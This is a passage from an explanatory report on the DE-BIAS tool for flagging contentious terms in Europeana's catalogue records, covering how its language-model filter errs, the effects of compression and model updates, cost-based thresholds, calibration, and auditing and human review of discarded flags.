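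Models can also miss offensive language even when the prompt includes examples of it. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) tested them on language that disparages autistic people. The prompt included 58 examples that described autism as a "deficit" or "illness" and that people had labelled offensive. The models still classified such descriptions as acceptable, apparently because they associated medical language with neutrality.

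An issue description could fail in the same way. If editors listed "deficit" as an ambiguous term, string matching would flag it in every text about a government's budget deficit. The model would probably remove those flags, but it might also remove the flag when "deficit" describes autism, against the editors' explicit advice.

A model may also apply a different standard to different groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* took hateful sentences from HateCheck and changed only the target, using seven groups. This changed Hy4's verdict on 10.5% of the sentence patterns, DeepSeek's on 6.2%, GLM's on 2.2% and MiniMax's on 0.9%. All four models had a balanced accuracy of at least 95% on the full collection, so the overall score did not reveal the difference. String matching can also be unfair if its list covers some groups better than others, but anyone can check that by reading the list.

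### Changes of language

In October 2024, users at a workshop for Europeana's data partners found that, even with disambiguation switched on, the tool flagged the Dutch words "zwart" (black) and "wit" (white) when these words described clothes. According to Rose, the Dutch editors then checked that every term needing disambiguation had the ambiguity marker, and the developers refined the Dutch part of the module. By the next test event on 9 December, the tool no longer flagged the colours of clothes.

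Rose does not say which change solved the problem. If a marker was missing, the fault lay in the vocabulary, because the model never received the word. If the marker was there, the model wrongly classified the description of a black coat as contentious. A user sees the same false flag in both cases, and would have seen it with string matching too, but the cause is harder to find in a tool with more parts. Rose also gives no figures on whether the refined module still flags "zwart" and "wit" where their use is contentious.

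The language of the prompt can also matter. In early tests, the DE-BIAS team used one English prompt for all five languages and told the model which language the text was in. The results were worse, so the team translated the prompt. Liartis and colleagues compared English instructions with translated ones for DETOEX and found no significant difference in quality. Neither team published figures.

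The two findings may be compatible, though the possible reasons are conjecture. DE-BIAS used fairly small models, some of them compressed, while DETOEX used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and, for Greek, a model adapted to that language. DETOEX also let its model reason before giving a verdict. A model limited to one word might answer an English question about a Dutch text with "ja", and a program that checks for "yes" could then discard a correct verdict.

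In research on related tasks, the best prompt language varies. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) tested how well four models detect stereotypes, and all four did better with Dutch prompts than with English ones, even on American stereotypes. The researchers suggest that safety training, which is mostly in English, has less influence on prompts in other languages. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) studied matching posts to existing fact-checks and found that English instructions usually worked better than instructions in the post's language. But when the prompt included examples, the Qwen3 models did better with the post's language. A team therefore has to compare prompt languages for its own model and task.

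The model is particularly weak on non-English slurs. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a Qwen model to handle English hate speech and tested it in other languages, where it did notably badly on slurs. Without that training, the model often translated the texts into English without being asked, which lowered its scores. String matching needs only an entry in the vocabulary to find a slur, and the vocabulary can also help the model by explaining slurs it doesn't know.

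### Compression and new versions

The full Mixtral model did not fit on the DE-BIAS team's graphics card, so the team could not run it there to compare its verdicts with those of the three-bit version they used.

Compressing a model can change many of its answers but barely change its average score. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes two earlier studies that found this. In one, 5% to 13.6% of answers changed between correct and incorrect, although accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. In the other, which covered 50 compressed models, up to 21% of answers to tests of social bias changed between biased and unbiased. Answers the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change. If compression corrects 40 out of 1,000 verdicts and makes 50 others wrong, accuracy falls by only one percentage point even though 90 verdicts change.

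How much compression is safe depends on the model and the task. *QuantiBias* (2026) asked models to continue articles that contained stereotypes. Moderately compressed models still tended to challenge or reject the stereotypes, but at 2.8 bits per parameter and below, every model either stopped doing so or failed to continue the article. The DE-BIAS version of Mixtral is only slightly above that level, but judging one word in a caption may be easier.

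Replacing a model with a newer version can change its verdicts more than rewording the prompt does. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), researchers asked different versions of the same models to review scientific papers. When the prompt said that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Across several prompts, the gap between versions was 43 to 79 percentage points, while changing the prompt moved a given version's acceptance rate by at most 25 points. Of the five model updates tested in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), some made the models mark essays more strictly and the rest made them more lenient.

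Reviewing papers and marking essays are only analogies for judging slurs, but *Hatevolution* (2025) cites research showing that updates to Perspective made its toxicity scores unreliable over time.

A provider can change a model without changing its name. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's programming interface. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The DE-BIAS team avoids this risk by running archived models on its own server. DETOEX used a dated version of Claude, which offers some protection, but its team does not control how long that version remains available.

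A language model can give different answers about the same text even with randomness switched off. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the number of texts a graphics card processes at once can change how it rounds numbers. The rounding differences are tiny, so they should change the answer only when "yes" and "no" are almost equally probable.

A word list's flags can also change, for example when editors add a term or replace the software that finds dictionary forms, but editors can compare two versions line by line to see which terms are new. Two versions of a language model differ in billions of numbers, so the only practical way to find which verdicts have changed is to run both on the same records.

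### Errors that nobody sees

The workshop users could complain about the Dutch colours because they saw the false flags on their screens. If the model had wrongly removed a flag, they would have seen a description with nothing highlighted, because the tool doesn't show removed matches to its users. The model also gives no reasons that anyone could check later.

If the model removed flags on Europeana at the minimum rate implied by the DE-BIAS test, 184 in every 1,000, it would have removed at least 17,000 and left the 77,000 annotations that were published. Most of these removals were probably correct, but visitors to the website cannot inspect them.

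Rose and Liartis advise users to switch disambiguation off if they feel the tool filters out too much. To judge this, users must already know their records well or run the tool twice and compare the results.

This difference can also influence how a tool develops. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues worry that false flags make users distrust the tool and take the whole subject less seriously, so they have good reason to act on complaints. Anyone who reads a record can report a false flag, and these complaints push developers to remove more flags. But there is little pressure in the other direction, because the only readers who will notice a missing flag are those who already know that the word is offensive and least need the explanation.

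## How should the model's verdicts be used?

On Europeana, the model's verdict determines only whether an explanation appears beside a word, and the catalogue text stays as the institution wrote it. Visitors can hover over or click a flagged term to read about its history in a pop-up window.

The tool produced 77,000 annotations from 7.9 million records. If the precision of 0.87 from the DE-BIAS team's own test also holds on the website, about 10,000 of those annotations are false. Most of them probably do little damage. A visitor who finds a note on racial theory beside a caption about a motor race can see that the two don't match, and Europeana can delete the note without touching the record. A wrong removal is worse because it hides the text that would show the mistake. Readers of a social network never see a deleted post, and if a museum deletes an old term, historians can no longer find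 the record by searching for that term.

Many museum professionals also prefer explanation to deletion. *Learnings from 'AI and heritage'* (Nesterov, 2024) describes a workshop where 45 people in eight groups suggested improvements to records and database entries with contentious terms. None suggested that replacing the term was enough, and participants stressed the need to explain why people had used it and why it had become inappropriate. One record used an old name for Roma people to describe a film about their problems in London. A participant asked whether replacing that name with "Roma" would transfer the description's negative associations to the new word.

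False labels can still do harm. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues warn that too many erode users' trust. Wuyts and Kaplanidi (2024), in *D6.3. Final Impact Assessment and Sustainability Report*, add that visitors may conclude that the tool does not work and think less of the whole website. They therefore set a higher standard for precision than for recall, and Europeana's staff check the quality of annotations before publishing them. The page design also limits the harm. When a tester asked for a more eye-catching icon beside flagged terms, the team kept the grey one because a coloured icon would draw unwanted attention to the word.

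### Who controls the filter

Whether the model checks a match at all depends on how someone uses the tool. These were the settings at the end of 2024:

| Version | Main users | Language model | Can users change this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone web application | Museum staff and researchers | Off by default | Yes |
| Metis Sandbox, Europeana's test environment | Institutions preparing records for Europeana | On | No |
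| Programming interface | Software developers | On by default | Yes, for each request |

Europeana's *Top 5 tips for using the DE-BIAS tool in the standalone version* recommends looking up which terms the vocabulary marks as ambiguous, and trying the model if a collection often contains them. If a collection has no such terms, using the model makes no difference.

Users do not always understand this choice. The project collected 22 survey responses at four test events in late 2024, and 95% of respondents agreed that the standalone tool was easy to use. According to Rose, they understood the name filter and the disambiguation option less well than the rest of the interface, even though presenters had just explained both. Some Sandbox users could not tell whether the filters were on. The team rewrote the explanations in the interface and added a prominent link to the manual.

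Users who don't understand the options probably won't change them. In the standalone version, they will then get the results of string matching, including many false flags that the model would have removed. They may blame the model for errors that came from string matching.

ThinkCode, the company that maintains the tool, promised full support for one year after the project ended in December 2024. Wuyts and Kaplanidi say that for the following four years the model will be off by default because it is expensive to run, though users can ask for it. Under this plan, the default changed at the start of 2026. The Sandbox sends its records through the same programming interface, but Wuyts and Kaplanidi do not say whether its users keep the model.

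### How certain should the model be?

The right balance between false flags and misses depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a use is derogatory, C_false the cost of a false flag and C_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the use has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

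*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) applies this rule to toxic comments and adds a third option, having a person decide at a fixed cost. Review is worthwhile when it costs less than both flagging the text and leaving it alone. The table works through two cases with invented costs, assuming that the reviewer always decides correctly.

| | Archive label | Post removal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false flag | 1 | 9 |
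| Cost of a miss | 4 | 1 |
| Flag if there is no reviewer | p above 0.20 | p above 0.90 |
| Cost of a review | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With a reviewer: leave alone | p below 0.125 | p below 0.50 |
| With a reviewer: send to the reviewer | p from 0.125 to 0.50 | p from 0.50 to 0.94 |
| With a reviewer: flag | p above 0.50 | p above 0.94 |

If a use has a 60% probability of being derogatory, labelling it in the archive has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for leaving it unlabelled. On the platform, removing the post has an expected loss of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for leaving it online. The archive should therefore add the label, while the platform should keep the post or ask a reviewer.

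These thresholds depend on a value judgement. In the main example in Yadav's study, missing a toxic comment counts as five times as bad as removing a harmless one. The threshold is then 1/6, so the platform would remove a comment that five out of six people considered acceptable. Someone who cares more about wrongful censorship would weight the two errors very differently.

A low threshold can also conflict with keeping users' trust. At a threshold of 0.20, about four out of five flags just above it are false. That may suit a curator who wants a private list of words to check, but it would make a public website look unreliable. Europeana could give false labels more weight, which would raise the threshold.

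All of this requires a probability, which a bare "yes" or "no" doesn't supply. The software could instead read the model's probability of "yes", but it would then need to compare these probabilities with people's judgements to check that the model is well calibrated. If it is, about 70% of the uses it gives a 70% probability are derogatory.

Current models differ in how well they meet this standard. Yadav asked 14 large models to estimate the probability that each of 56 comments was toxic. The average gap between their estimates and the human ratings ranged from 0.05 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5, though these figures are rough because there were so few comments. A cheaper model that its developers sell for making calibrated decisions did badly on a much larger collection. Among comments to which it gave a 97% probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called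 the comment toxic. A platform that removed comments above a 90% threshold would have deleted these, even though about half the raters had not called them toxic.

Labelled examples can correct part of this error. They reduced the cheap model's average gap on a random sample of comments from 0.33 to 0.13. A museum could make a general correction like this without examples for every term, but the result could still be wrong for individual terms.

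### Checking the discarded matches

An institution can recover the flags that the model removed by running the same records twice, with the name filter on both times and the language model on only for the second run. The model discarded any match that appears in the first list but not in the second.

Reading every match the model dismissed would defeat the purpose of the filter, so the institution draws a random sample. It should mix in some matches the model kept, so that readers cannot guess the model's verdict from a match being in the sample. At least two people should judge each match with the vocabulary's description beside it.

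Suppose that the sample contains 300 discarded matches and that readers consider 15 of them contentious. The estimated rate of wrong removals, r, is 15/300, or 5%. Another sample would give a slightly different number, so the institution also needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is:

(r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With r = 0.05 and n = 300, the interval runs from about 3% to 8%.

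Wrongly removing 5% of the discarded matches can still mean a serious loss. If the model discarded 10,000 matches and kept 2,000 correct ones, it wrongly removed about 500 of the roughly 2,500 contentious uses that string matching had found, or one in five. Using the ends of the interval for the 5% rate, the loss is between 13% and 29%. The institution should therefore compare the estimated number of wrong removals with the number of correct flags that remain.

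A simple random sample mostly contains common terms, so if the model always discards a term with only 20 matches among the 10,000, the sample will probably contain one of them or none. The institution can instead sample each important term separately and weight each term's results by its number of discarded matches. The audit cannot find contentious words that string matching missed.

### When the model cannot tell

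A model that can only answer "yes" or "no" has to guess when a subject heading is a single word. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) gave models two more possible answers for content moderation, one for too little evidence and one for cases the policy did not cover. They propose sending the first kind to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the policy.

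The same distinction would help with flagged terms. If the heading "Race" gives too little evidence, the program could add the record's title and description and ask again. If the vocabulary's description does not cover how a caption uses a word, the editors could revise the entry. Europeana planned to leave the vocabulary open to public comments after the project, so outside readers could also point out gaps.

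But models rarely answer that they cannot tell. In this study, they chose the two extra answers in fewer than 5% of cases. Those answers still helped to predict mistakes, particularly for two small Gemini models, but most wrong verdicts were an ordinary "yes" or "no". The study covered hate, violence and other moderation categories, so models could choose the extra answers more often for ambiguous catalogue terms.

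Unreadable replies need a separate rule. Bachar and colleagues had the program repeat the request up to three times. With the DE-BIAS tool's settings, the same prompt should produce the same unreadable reply, so a second attempt would need different wording.

If that fails too, the program can keep the match or drop it, which is the default that Menis and Liartis describe. Applying the cost rule is more principled. An unreadable reply provides little evidence about the word, so the best available estimate may be the share of the term's earlier matches that were contentious. If that share is 30%, an archive with a threshold of 0.20 should keep the flag, while a platform with a removal threshold of 0.90 should leave the post online. Keeping the match adds no errors beyond those of string matching, so it is the safer choice for a list that a curator will check.

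### Asking several models

The archive could run three models on each match and take the majority verdict. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they all make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10% despite the cost of running two extra models.

Different models can make the same mistake, as when all eight in Patel and colleagues' test misread the baseball player's name. One likely reason is that models from different companies learn from much of the same public text.

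Disagreement may therefore be more useful than the vote. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a system that judges two versions of the same content, one in plain English and one that mixes languages, and sends the case to a person if the decisions differ. The system is a simple baseline in the paper, and it compares two versions of a text rather than several models, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

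### Sending doubtful cases to people

The evidence on human review is better, although it comes from moderation in general. Bachar and colleagues trained a small program to predict when a model's verdict was wrong. The program used the probabilities of the possible answers, the model's stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" replies. They compared it with simpler rules based only on the answer probabilities.

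These results are for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and cover 900 verdicts about English texts. The error counts are calculated from the published scores.

| | Trust every verdict | Best simple rule | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts sent to a person | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught, out of 150 | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Errors missed | 150 | 33 | 45 |
| Published cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
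| Cost of reviews and missed errors | $127 | about $207 | about $118 |

The trained program needed less than half as many reviews as the simple rule and caught almost as many errors. But the fall in cost to $38 is misleading, because the researchers' formula leaves out the cost of errors that reviewers catch and then also subtracts it as a saving. The last row of the table adds up only the costs of reviews and missed errors, using the study's assumption that a review costs about 64% as much as an error. By this measure, the trained program saves about 7% compared with trusting every verdict, and the simple rule costs far more than having no review.

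Review is more worthwhile when errors have serious consequences, as they do when a platform removes posts. It may not be worthwhile for a museum that only wants to add labels. Training the program also took about 3,500 labelled examples, and the results were mixed on a second collection of videos in 12 languages. Asking models to reason before answering did not help, because it made them more confident without making their confidence more accurate.

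The cases that are difficult for people may also differ from those that are difficult for models. In Yadav's larger test, the cheap model's confidence predicted which comments had divided human raters no better than chance, and it was often very high for sarcastic ones. If people review only the low-confidence cases, they could therefore miss satire and reclaimed slurs. The collection had no labels for reclaimed use, so the study did not directly measure the risk of missing reclaimed slurs.

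Asking the cheap model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, helped identify comments that divided raters. Raters had often disagreed about a comment when the model's answers to several of these questions were uncertain. This uncertainty predicted disagreement with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was only 0.52 on a separate collection of hate speech, so a museum cannot assume that similar questions would work for its records.

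The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* recommends automating easy cases and giving human experts the model's reasons in hard ones. Reviewers should probably read the text and form an opinion before seeing the model's reasons, since a model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict.

Reviewers who receive only doubtful cases never see the system's high-confidence errors. In the GPT-4o mini test, 45 of the 150 errors bypassed human review. An institution with a review process therefore also needs to check a random sample of the verdicts that nobody reviewed.
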